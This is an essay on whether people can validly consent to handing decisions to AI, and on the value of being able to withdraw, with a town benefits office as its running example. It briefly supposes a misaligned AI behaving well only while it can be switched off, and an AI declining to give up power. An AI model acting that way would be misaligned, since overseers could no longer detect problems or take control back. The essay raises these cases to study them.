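Leaving a trial is harder for people with experimental brain implants. In deep brain stimulation, electrodes inside the brain deliver small electric pulses. *Publication of Study Exit Procedures in Clinical Trials of Deep Brain Stimulation* explains that someone who leaves a trial of such a device must choose between surgery to remove it and continued use of an experimental implant. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (2026) states that participants may still withdraw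 at any time and may request or refuse removal.

The right to withdraw is worth little to a participant who cannot afford to have her device removed. One group of clinicians and ethicists argued that researchers should not have to pay for removal if the cost would make their research unsustainable. *The ethics of explantation* (2021) objects that this makes a participant's basic rights depend on the project's finances. The objection seems right, since the researchers implanted the device and could have set money aside beforehand.

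Other participants want to stay. *Consent in flux* (2026) argues that someone who agrees before the operation that doctors may later remove her implant can agree only provisionally, because she does not yet know what living with it is like. Similarly, if the town ended the AI system after three years, a claimant who had come to depend on same-day decisions would lose something, though she could hardly expect the town to keep a system that wronged her neighbours.

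Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, restricts withdrawal the most. The organs usually come from pigs, and doctors worry that a pig virus might infect a recipient and spread. American guidance therefore recommends that consent forms disclose lifelong surveillance. In *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, Denner (2026) describes a dispute over whether recipients should have to give up their right to withdraw from monitoring. Some writers would require it. Others reply that the right is fundamental, and that if the danger of infection is great enough to override it, perhaps surgeons should not be doing these operations yet.

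Denner thinks the dilemma disappears in practice. Recipients need immunosuppressive drugs for the rest of their lives, so they have to keep seeing their doctors. Anyone who stopped treatment would lose the organ and die, and would then pose no risk to others. This probably predicts how most patients will behave, but it is odd to defend a right to withdraw by saying that using it would be fatal. Stopping would also not always be fatal, because a patient who loses a transplanted kidney can often return to dialysis. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* (2026) notes that removing an animal organ does not necessarily end the need for monitoring, and recommends that doctors distinguish between leaving the research and giving up one's continuing responsibilities to public health.

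The risk extends to people who never joined the trial. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of about forty specialists, who want recipients' partners and households to learn the symptoms of infection and cooperate with checks. The specialists oppose requiring these people's formal consent before the operation, because that would let others decide for a competent patient. This is reasonable while the danger looks small. A pig virus reached the first patient to receive a pig heart and contributed to his death, as Denner recounts, but it multiplies in the transplanted organ and does not infect human cells. Doctors have so far found no pig virus spreading to recipients' close contacts. Even so, the policy exposes a recipient's husband to a risk that he did not accept and can escape only by moving out.

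Hawthorne and colleagues also see value in asking for consent in stages, first to being approached, then to being assessed and taught about the procedure, and finally to the operation. The patient can leave freely at each stage before surgery, so she learns as much as possible while she can still act on it. At the benefits office, by contrast, residents learn most about the system after the caseworkers have started to leave.

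### Collingridge's dilemma

Doctors usually know before an operation which ways of withdrawing it will rule out, but people who adopt a new technology may find out only when they try to give it up. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). In one of his examples, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

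People learn a technology's effects late for much the same reason that the technology becomes harder to control. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, young technologies are still changing, and their effects become clear only as people build them into products, use them widely and fit them into social and economic life. By then, many people have arranged their work and homes around them.

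A resident can easily refuse in the first year, but she cannot yet know what she would be refusing, so her consent is not informed. By the tenth year she knows very well, but nobody is left to decide her claim by hand, so her consent is not voluntary. Even if she has a right to withdraw throughout those ten years, there may be no time when she both understands what she would be withdrawing from and can withdraw.

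*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that this is not a true dilemma. One reason to agree is that knowledge and control both change gradually, so there may be a period when people know enough and can still act. Suppose the town needs three years to learn how the system treats disabled claimants, and could rebuild the old service at any time in the first five. It then has two years to make an informed refusal. If its caseworkers leave faster and it can rebuild only in the first two years, it has no such period. The town can lengthen the period by testing difficult claims early, or by paying caseworkers to stay.

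The town could also let the period pass without deciding anything. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. Someone who opts makes a large and often irreversible choice her own, whereas someone who drifts enters a future through inertia or the momentum of a procedure. A resident who may leave on any day, but never has to decide on a particular day, can easily drift, so her staying for five years is weak evidence that she approves. The town could make each step expire after two years unless the council votes to renew it, so that the delegation ends if nobody acts.

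### What an exit is worth

The value of a trial depends heavily on whether the exit works. Suppose full, irreversible delegation leaves the town 10 better off with probability 0.7 and 20 worse off with probability 0.3. Its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Refusing is worth 0, so delegating is only slightly better.

Now suppose the town can run a trial first. The trial costs 2, mostly the wages of caseworkers who keep the old service going. The town continues and gains 10 if the trial goes well, and otherwise stops and loses nothing more. The trial is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5, so being able to stop turns a marginal gamble into a good one.

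That assumes the exit always works. If it works only with probability *q*, the town still loses 20 in some of the bad cases, and the trial is worth 5 − 6(1 − *q*). When *q* is one third, the trial is worth 1, the same as full delegation with no trial. Below one third, the exit works too seldom to justify giving up 2 for it, and the town would do better to delegate outright. Below one sixth, the trial is worse than refusing to delegate.

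An exit can fail because nobody notices that things have gone badly, or because people notice but cannot restore the old service. The chance that it works is therefore the chance of noticing multiplied by the chance of then being able to leave. If the town would notice in 60% of bad cases and could leave in 55% of those, *q* is 33%. The exit would be worth almost nothing, even though the council thought it had a better than even chance at each step.

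The calculation also assumes that the probability of a bad result is 0.3, but for many delegation paths nobody knows the probability. If it is *p*, full delegation is worth 10 − 30*p* and the trial is worth 8 − 30*p* + 20*pq*.

| Probability of a bad result | Full delegation | Trial, exit always works | Trial, exit works half the time | Trial, exit never works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
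| 30% | 1 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 50% | −5 | 3 | −2 | −7 |

Experts who disagree about whether the risk is 10% or 50% will also disagree about whether the town should delegate outright. If the town has a reliable exit, they can all support a trial, because it has positive value at either risk. A reliable exit helps with deep uncertainty in the same way as a cap on the worst loss. If the exit works only half the time, the experts will disagree again, because the trial is worth 6 if the risk is 10% and −2 if it is 50%.

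The exit must be far more reliable if the possible loss is a catastrophe. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 20 and its probability is still 0.3, the trial is worth 5 − 300(1 − *q*), which is better than refusing only if the exit works in more than 98% of bad cases. A trial of a handover might also give no warning, since a misaligned system could behave well for as long as people were able to switch it off. In that case, *q* would be lowest when the possible loss was catastrophic.

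### Whether people can still do the work

There is little evidence on how often exits fail, but doctors have begun to study one part of the problem, whether people keep a skill after AI has helped them with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. A Polish study published in 2025 compared how experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics adopted it. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats the drop as a warning sign and not as proof, because other things may have changed at the clinics between the two periods.

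A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

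| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations during a period when they were using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping, and a habit like that might fade quickly.

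Their trial was too small to rule out a real decline. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. More encouragingly, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the past records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better.

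So lasting skill loss is unproven in colonoscopy, but the benefits office probably has more reason to worry. A doctor who uses AI still handles the instrument and watches the screen, while a caseworker at the third step stops deciding claims except on appeal. None of these studies followed people who had given up the work for years, or new staff who had never learned it. Sánchez recommends measuring how people perform with and without AI. To do this, the office could have caseworkers decide a fixed share of new claims unaided and have an auditor check the results.

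People must also notice that something is wrong, and the evidence that they do is less reassuring. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in using AI still followed its mistaken advice. A tool that hospitals used to warn of sepsis was only moderately better than chance at predicting which patients would develop it, and routine use had not revealed the problem.

John Stuart Mill described a political version of this danger in *On Liberty* (1859). He imagined a state that had drawn all its ablest people into the bureaucracy. Everyone else would lack the practical experience to criticise it, and a ruler could make no reform against its interests. Mill thought the Russian tsar was in this position, since he could send any official to Siberia but could not govern without the bureaucracy. Even a revolution would change little, with "nobody else being capable of taking their place".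 A council that may vote to remove the AI system but has no one else to decide claims has about as much power over it as the tsar had over his officials.

### Consent that stays in the system

Even a town that kept all its caseworkers could not reverse everything. Pistilli and Trevelin identify three problems with consent to AI. The scope problem is that people agree to an unlimited range of uses. The temporality problem is that they cannot meaningfully withdraw that agreement later. The autonomy trap is that agreeing undermines a person's future choices.

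Of these, the temporality problem weakens the argument from withdrawal the most. If a company trains a model on an actor's voice, deleting the recordings afterwards does not by itself remove what the model has learned from them. The actor could tolerate a vague consent form if he could cancel it once he heard how the company was using his voice. Without that remedy, he has to settle the terms before he signs, when he knows least about how his voice will be used.

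Pistilli and Trevelin are mainly concerned with personal data and likenesses. The temporality problem is probably milder for a benefits claimant, because the system may have learned something from her file but is unlikely to imitate her. She has more to fear from the autonomy trap, because each claimant who accepts the system gives the office less reason to keep the staff who could handle her case if she withdrew. Among other things, Pistilli and Trevelin propose personal AI assistants that would monitor how other systems use a person's data and alert that person to new uses. Such an assistant could help the claimant notice a problem, but she would then depend on one AI system to know when to withdraw from another.

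### Giving up the exit on purpose

A town might also close the exit deliberately and say that residents had agreed to that too. Mill considered an extreme agreement of this kind, in which a man sells himself into slavery. He thought the law was right to treat the contract as void, and that the principle of freedom does not require that anyone be "free not to be free". We normally leave people alone because we respect their liberty, and because a person's choice is evidence that he finds the result desirable or at least bearable. The slave gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act. After that, his staying is not evidence that he finds his condition desirable or bearable, because he cannot leave.

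The argument from withdrawal also applies to someone who gives up the right to leave. If staying can show consent only when a person could have left, she can no longer confirm her consent by staying as she learns more. Her first decision, made when she knew least, has to justify everything that follows.

Mill thought the reasoning applied well beyond slavery. Apart from contracts about money, he doubted that any agreement should completely bar people from changing their minds. He accepted that someone who has encouraged others to rely on him takes on moral obligations to them, but he did not think this should make much difference to his legal freedom to leave. On that view, a supplier that had built a data centre for the town might deserve compensation if the council cancelled the system, but could not insist that the town keep the system.

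Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, recounts how the philosopher Gerald Dworkin drew a general principle from Mill's example. Dworkin held that we may interfere with a person's choice for her own good only to preserve a wider range of freedom for her. He thought this could also justify laws requiring seat belts. It is unclear how the principle applies to handover, because supporters of handover expect a benevolent superintelligence to make people healthier and richer, and so to give them more options than they have now.

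Sneddon replies that freedom matters only as a means to autonomy, which comes in two forms. Shallow autonomy is making particular choices in the right way, while deep autonomy is being a person who rules herself. He thinks we may limit the first to protect the second. A slave with a generous master might choose his meals, his friends and his hobbies and still not rule his own life. This distinction identifies what would be missing from a comfortable handover to AI better than counting people's options does. It fits the handover imperfectly, since someone can run her own life well in a country where she has almost no political influence.

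Feinberg's principle, which protects voluntary choices that harm only the person who makes them, is harder to reconcile with Mill's view. It seems to give a person the right to become a slave if the choice is fully voluntary, although Arneson notes in *Mill versus Paternalism* that Feinberg would let the state step in briefly to find out whether it was. But a state can refuse to enforce a slavery contract without forbidding anyone to keep it. The man may go on obeying his master, but the law won't force him to return if he stops. Similarly, a state could let towns use AI as much as they wished and still refuse to enforce a clause that stopped a later council from cancelling the arrangement.

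Some irrevocable choices are valid. A woman who gives her brother a kidney cannot ask for it back, but few people doubt that she could consent. She knows what she is giving, and her brother gains no power over what she does next. Someone who contracts into slavery agrees to obey, for life, commands that nobody has yet thought of. An irreversible handover to AI is more like the slavery contract than the kidney donation, because the person could not withdraw and would not know what the AI would decide. Occasional chances to leave would make a large difference. *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism* (Pérez Salazar, 2021) discusses C. L. Ten's reading of Mill, on which servitude with regular opportunities to regain one's liberty would be a different case.

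A serious argument for limiting the right to withdraw is that the wrong people may use it. In "AI 2040", the AI system holds the nuclear missiles so that a president cannot launch them as part of a coup. This protection would fail if the president could dismiss the system at will. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast for a similar reason, because he knew he might beg to be released once he heard the Sirens. Some writers have proposed "Ulysses contracts" in which recipients of pig organs would promise in advance never to withdraw from monitoring. Denner rejects the comparison. Such contracts come from psychiatry, where a patient expects a period in which she will be unable to decide well, but a transplant recipient who changes her mind after ten years may be thinking clearly.

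A coup resembles the psychiatric case more closely than a change of mind does. But protecting the missiles from a coup requires only that no one person can take them back quickly. Two legislatures could keep the power to take them back, voting twice with a year in between, without giving it to a president. Ulysses was also tied up only until the ship had passed the Sirens, and his crew could untie him.

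Such an exit still depends on the AI system giving up control when the legislatures vote. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, is relevant to part of this problem. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, it directs Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. A model that reliably followed this rule would be unlikely to help an official who wanted to abolish the legislatures' vote.

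The rule is less helpful when the transfer of power looks legitimate. If a large majority of voters approve an irrevocable handover after years of advice from AI systems, people will disagree about whether the vote made it legitimate, and the model would have to take a side. A model that refused the power would be preserving the voters' ability to withdraw, against their stated wishes. The law does much the same for Mill's slave, except that a later parliament can repeal a law.

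## Who could consent on behalf of everyone affected?

A vote can authorise a handover only if it binds the people who voted against it, and some people have refused in advance. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) objects to letting even a benevolent superintelligence direct humanity and wants the words "I do not consent" on record. If a handover needed the agreement of every person it affected, Zhou's refusal would be enough to rule it out.

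Doctors can give every patient a veto because one patient's refusal does not stop the others from getting treatment. The benefits office cannot give every resident a veto at the fourth step, because the whole town shares one set of eligibility rules and a single refusal would block the change for everyone. Suppose the town has 10,000 adults and each is independently 99.9% likely to accept the change. The chance that all of them accept is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who knew that only her signature was missing could also demand a large payment for it.

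A veto also imposes on other people. If one resident blocks the new system, a neighbour who has waited five months for a payment keeps waiting, and he never agreed to that either.

Letting each person's acceptance count for everyone would be no better. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, points out that the buyer of a self-driving car signs consent forms but the pedestrian it might hit never does. He adds that companies' lawyers write those forms to shift risk onto the user. Nobody in the transaction has any reason to think about the pedestrian.

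### Majorities and their representatives

Green's remedy is "societal informed consent", which he says engineering ethicists have discussed for more than a decade with little effect outside their field. He concedes that sending a detailed form to everyone in the United States would be hopelessly impractical. Elected officials would have to act for the public, as they do on foreign policy and education, after a society-wide conversation about which uses of AI people want. Green is surely right that someone should ask the public, but he does not explain how to determine whether society has consented. An official acting on behalf of pedestrians may also have a conflicting interest, such as wanting a car factory in her district.

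A referendum would at least produce a definite answer. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people who unanimously form a political community agree, by doing so, to let its majority decide. David Hume replied that hardly anyone has made such an agreement. He compared people who supposedly consent by staying in their country to a man who wakes up on a ship at sea and can leave only by jumping overboard. Even if Locke was right, a majority's authority has limits, since a town's voters can raise taxes but cannot give one resident's kidney to another.

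Majorities can also vote for risks that fall mainly on other people. Suppose 600 of the town's 10,000 adults claim benefits. All 600 could vote against automation and still be outvoted, 5,100 to 4,900, by neighbours who expect lower taxes and will never file a claim. The town could prevent this by also requiring a majority among claimants.

It is hard even to say who should vote on a handover to superintelligence. "AI 2040" starts with a deal between the United States and China, whose people make up about a fifth of humanity. Even if all of them voted for the eventual handover, about four-fifths of the people affected would have had no say.

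### Consent that people would have given

When people cannot consent, one can ask what they would have agreed to. Doctors do this for an unconscious patient who will die without surgery, and Judge Cardozo made an exception to the consent requirement for such emergencies in Mary Schloendorff's case.

John Rawls applied the idea to a whole society, asking what principles people would choose for it if they did not know their own place in it. A supporter of handover could argue that people who did not know whether they would be benefit claimants or owners of an AI company would choose a benevolent superintelligence, because it would look after them either way.

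Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. In his example, a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned what it was worth, is not obliged to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. What people would have chosen may be evidence that an arrangement is fair, but it does not waive anybody's claims. In medicine, a patient's actual answer also overrides a hypothetical one. The surgeon in Schloendorff could not have defended operating against his patient's refusal by arguing that a better-informed patient would have said yes.

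Some people have proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if it were wiser, and then act on that. Zhou thinks humanity has no such shared will, because every person and every group is a coalition of wills struggling for control. He argues that a permanent settlement would therefore create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. He may exaggerate how divided people are, since most agree that they don't want to starve. But where people do disagree, somebody has to decide which of their wishes a wiser humanity would keep, and the people affected cannot check the result. Conitzer's ants likewise could not check the council's conclusion that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

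### Experiments on a whole society

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology is a kind of experiment on society, because nobody fully knows what it will do until people use it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) lists sixteen conditions for doing so responsibly. Many concern safety. The people in charge should contain the risks, monitor the results, expand slowly, avoid lock-in, and be able and willing to stop. Other conditions partly substitute for individual consent. Democratically legitimate bodies should approve the experiment, and the people subjected to it should be informed, have influence over it and be able to withdraw. Van de Poel also asks for extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of dangers and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm.

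Under these conditions, the claimants who lost the vote could insist that the office first try the system on a few hundred claims and pay for its mistakes, without having to foresee anything. But few experiments will meet all sixteen conditions, and someone has to judge which failures matter. At the fifth step, the town could no longer stop or avoid lock-in, and better leaflets would do little to make up for that.

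Scientists who study geoengineering have had a similar debate about a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might prevent deadly heat waves, but it might also shift rainfall, and no country could opt out. Stopping suddenly after many years would also be dangerous, because the warming that the particles had masked would return quickly.

Under the Oxford Principles, which a group of British academics drew up in 2009, geoengineering researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of the people their work affects. Pak-Hang Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, complains that people in this debate call for consent, or reject proposals for lack of it, without examining what they mean by it. The definition matters because requiring explicit consent from everyone would rule out even a modest outdoor trial. Governments could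 consent to a trial on their people's behalf, but many people live under governments they did not choose.

In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test equipment for a later geoengineering experiment. The flight was not meant to release any particles and would have put hardly anyone in danger. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of the region, objected along with Swedish environmental groups, and the flight never took place. The objectors were refusing what the research might lead to, and they did so at the first step, when stopping was still easy. But they had no more authority to refuse for the whole world than the researchers had to go ahead. People in hot countries, who might have gained the most from the research, had no say in stopping it.

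### The Lisbon judgment

Elected representatives seem the most practical substitute for everyone's consent, but voters lend them power for only a few years at a time, and it is unclear how much of it representatives may give away. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) considered this question in a case about the Treaty of Lisbon, which enlarged the European Union's powers and allowed governments to change some EU rules later without negotiating a new treaty. Several members of the German parliament, the Bundestag, were among those who challenged the law approving the treaty.

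The judges let them sue as ordinary citizens, on the basis of their right to vote. They wrote that the "act of voting would lose its meaning" if the elected parliament did not keep enough responsibilities and powers of its own. A voter can therefore complain that parliament has given too much away, even if it acted by a proper majority and she voted for that majority. According to Wohlfahrt (2009), the court then answered three questions: whether the EU was democratic enough for the German constitution, whether the treaty gave up German sovereignty, and whether the Bundestag kept sufficiently weighty powers.

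The court held that parliament may transfer specific powers to the EU but not open-ended authority. In particular, it may not let the EU decide what powers the EU has, which German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. Some clauses of the treaty came close to allowing this because they permitted later changes that nobody could fully specify in 2009. The judges required parliament to decide again when such changes came up, and set stricter requirements for vaguer clauses.

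| What the treaty allowed later | What the court required first |
|---|---|
| Governments give up their national vetoes in a subject area that the treaty already defines sufficiently | No new law, but parliament must take responsibility in some other suitable way |
| Governments give up their vetoes in areas that the treaty does not single out | A new German law |
| The EU acts to achieve the treaty's aims where the treaty gives it no specific power | A new German law |

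In the second case, the treaty already gave each national parliament six months to object. The judges considered this insufficient because a parliament that does not respond has not made a decision.

The judges also held that member states must keep enough room to shape their own economic, cultural and social conditions. They considered criminal law, the use of force, basic decisions on taxing and spending, and social welfare especially sensitive. Parliament could not make Germany part of a European federal state, however large its majority. Only the people could decide that, by freely adopting a new constitution.

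The court upheld the treaty but struck down an accompanying law because it gave parliament too small a role in later changes. Germany could not complete its ratification until parliament passed a better law, which it did within three months.

Many scholars criticized the judgment. Schönberger (2009), in *Lisbon in Karlsruhe*, thought that probably no other judgment in the court's history had an argument so at odds with its result. Niedobitek (2009) objected that the court, by telling parliament and government how to rewrite the law, had restricted their freedom to arrange their relationship with each other. Halberstam and Möllers (2009), in *The German Constitutional Court Says 'Ja Zu Deutschland!'*, accused the court of making itself the sole arbiter of Germany's constitutional destiny, "even above the people themselves".

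This last charge is the most serious for using the judgment as a model, since it would be odd to protect self-government by letting eight judges overrule it. The charge seems fair against the list of sensitive subjects, which no voter approved. It is less convincing against the demand that parliament vote again on each vague power, because a second vote leaves the decision with elected representatives. The court left the final step to the people, although its judges would presumably decide when Germany had reached it.

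### The Lisbon test at the benefits office

The EU is a milder case than the office's AI system because Germans elect members of the European Parliament and their government votes in the Council, whereas the town has no vote in the AI system. The Treaty of Lisbon also confirmed that any member state may leave the EU, as Britain did in 2020. So if a national parliament has to be definite about what it transfers to the EU, a town council should be at least as definite about what it transfers to an AI system.

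At the fourth step, the council limits the system's rules only by setting a budget, which doesn't restrict whom the system may refuse. This gives the system almost unlimited authority over welfare, one of the subjects the German judges most wanted elected bodies to keep under their control.

The council could repair this without writing every rule itself. It could define the purpose of each payment, list the groups who must remain eligible, and set a minimum amount. Within those limits, the system might update the rent ceilings each year from a published index, and the council could approve the new figures by a simple resolution. A new ground for refusing people would need a full debate and vote. The council would have to actively approve new rules, because if they took effect unless it objected within thirty days, a busy council would let most of them through. It would also have to limit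 how many proposals it received. If the system sent 400 a year, or about eight a week, councillors would soon approve them as readily as programmers approve an agent's commands.

The fifth step is harder to reconcile with the test. Whoever chooses the next decision-maker largely determines how it will use its powers, and perhaps how far it will stretch them. Even if an outside auditor kept the successor within fixed powers, residents would be electing councillors who could not run the service differently. The judges thought that voting loses its meaning in that situation.

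On the court's reasoning, even a unanimous council could not authorise the fifth step, because the power it would give up belongs to the voters. A referendum would put the question to the right people, provided they voted before the caseworkers left.

### People not yet born

Even a perfect referendum would leave out a child who is born ten years later and claims disability benefit as an adult. Nearly everyone likewise lives under a constitution that other people adopted. Thomas Jefferson thought this unjust, and in 1789 he suggested to James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after nineteen years, his estimate of how long it took for most of the adults who had made it to die. Madison answered that the living inherit improvements from the dead and may owe something in return, and that a government due to expire on a fixed date would be unstable.

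Future people's wishes will depend on the decision, as the contented residents' approval did after twenty years. This weakens any attempt to justify the decision by what they would want. Such an appeal is still more defensible for the unborn than for the living, because the unborn have given no actual answer that it could override.

Derek Parfit pointed out that large decisions affect who meets whom and when they have children, and so change which people come to exist. Someone born a century after a handover to AI could hardly complain that it had made her worse off, since she would never have been born without it. Parfit did not conclude that such choices are harmless, and she could still object that she has no say in how she lives.

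A more promising idea is to leave later people able to choose for themselves. Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which parents can violate by closing off choices the children ought to make as adults. Germany's constitutional court took a related view in 2021, when it found that a climate law violated young people's freedom by leaving too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030.

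For the town, this would mean keeping a working alternative. If each of the twelve caseworkers costs $60,000 a year, together they cost $720,000, or $72 for each of the 10,000 adults, which is noticeable but not ruinous. The town would also need records that a person can read and regular votes in which residents can take the work back.

Keeping options open for future generations only partly addresses their inability to consent. They will not have accepted the risks that earlier generations took, and if those risks lead to extinction, nobody will be left to choose. Refusing AI closes options too. If a slower start delays a cure by twenty years, the patients who die in the meantime cannot choose differently later. Still, a later generation can usually adopt a technology that an earlier one turned down, but it may be unable to take power back from a superintelligence. This is a good reason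 to be more cautious about permanent handover than about delay, though a weaker one if delay allows somebody else to build a dangerous system first.

### What the public has said

People alive today can at least answer questions. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked the most direct ones, surveying just over 2,000 people, selected to be representative of American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports the results.

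| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Teslo is a critic of handover, but other pollsters have found similar unease. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said about right, and 8% said too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),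 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

These answers depend on how the question is worded. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which seems inconsistent with the 58% who would push the button. Perhaps some people thought pushing it would let them keep the AI they already had, or perhaps the button appealed to them as an easy way to settle the argument.

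The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, puts the number of signatories at over 133,000. The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

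The Statement does not define strong buy-in. It could mean 51% in an American poll, 80% in a referendum in every country, or whatever approval the companies produced by advertising. The definition hardly matters at present, because current support is not close to meeting any reasonable one.

The poll would not count as consent even if its numbers were reversed. Someone who answers a poll is giving an opinion and doesn't think she is permitting anything. She may hear only a sentence of explanation, and she can't ask questions or attach conditions. If 68% had said they would love to let a superintelligence decide everything, that would not have given any company the right to build one, and the 2,000 people in the sample could not have waived the claims of everyone else. The people who signed the Statement come closer to giving or refusing permission, because they knew what they were signing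 and did so deliberately, but they signed only for themselves.

Polls can refute a claim that the public consents more easily than they can provide that consent. A company that says the public has quietly accepted handover, or would accept it if asked, is making a factual claim, and the evidence so far is against it. The company might reply that people would change their minds if they understood more. That is possible, and the way to find out is to explain handover to people and ask them again.

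### The state as a service provider

Scott Alexander doubts that consent is the right thing to look for. In *Against Against Handover*, an essay from October 2026, he treats the state as a provider of services that people may automate if doing so improves the service. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth even at humans' expense. Under handover, people still put their own interests first, and may conclude that aligned AIs in positions of control would serve those interests best. Alexander's versions of handover range from a "Night Watchman" to "God".

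There are good arguments for delegating to AI without the consent of everyone affected. Residents do not vote on how their town purifies its water, and few would want to. Nobody alive today consented to the existing state either, so it seems unfair to reject an AI government for failing a test that no human government has passed. People who defend the value of human judgement are usually not the ones waiting for a payment. A claimant whose rent is due on Friday may reasonably prefer a correct AI decision in ten minutes to a human decision in five months.

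The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more careful version of this idea, which he called the service conception of authority. On his view, an authority is legitimate if people better follow the reasons they already have by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. They need not consent to it or understand its reasoning. But Rost notes that Raz's account applies only where people can still judge the authority's performance for themselves. Residents can do this at the third step if auditors check the decisions and claimants can appeal. If a superintelligence ran the economy, people might have to rely on its own reports of how well it was doing.

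Others reply that governing well does not give anyone the right to govern, and David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor who knows what her neighbour should eat may advise him, but she has no right to make him follow her advice. Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. By that standard, even a perfectly kind superintelligence would dominate its citizens if they had no effective way to contest what it did. Defenders of local self-government also think it valuable in its own right, so a town may have reason to run its own affairs even when a distant authority would run them more efficiently.

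Rost tests a superintelligence with limited powers of government against six requirements, including accountability, legitimacy and non-domination, and finds that it structurally fails four. He thinks better institutions might repair two of these failures by limiting the superintelligence's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two failures are that citizens could not follow the superintelligence's reasons or effectively contest its power, and he thinks repairing these would need new political theory. Central banks also make decisions that most voters cannot follow, but parliaments can monitor them, judge their results and take their powers back.

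Alexander could answer that self-government is one good among several. People who value it might still trade some of it for longer lives or an end to poverty, much as they trade free time for wages. Many probably would. The polls do not settle the question, because respondents who reject an AI-run world may not have considered what they would accept in return.

But both sides agree to an exchange. People who hire an accountant may let him make nearly every decision about their money, but nobody thinks a better accountant could take over the account without asking. Customers choose their suppliers and can usually dismiss them, so the comparison with a service provider still implies consent. It supports automating the benefits office's work as long as residents can still have someone else do it, but gives much less support to automating the council, because residents use the council to decide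 what service they want.

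## What would have to be disclosed for the consent to be valid?

Whether residents sign individually or consent through a council vote, somebody has to explain what the office is asking for. Nobody can describe the endpoint, but the office can describe its current system, what it doesn't know, and how it will decide what to do next. Residents can then judge whether to trust the people and procedures that will shape the outcome.

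### What residents need to know

The office should first disclose what the system does now and how often it makes mistakes. Residents will live under this arrangement as soon as they agree, and it is the part of the delegation path that an outsider can check.

The office should then list what it does not know, separating questions that a test could answer from those that nobody can answer yet. Suppose it doesn't know how well the system handles disability claims. Testing it on old files would show this within months, so a resident has good reason to say "not yet". But no test today can show how well caseworkers will decide claims by hand after five years of hearing only appeals. Waiting a few months would not help, so she should ask for a limit on the damage instead. If the office calls both things unknown, she cannot tell that a test could have answered the first question.

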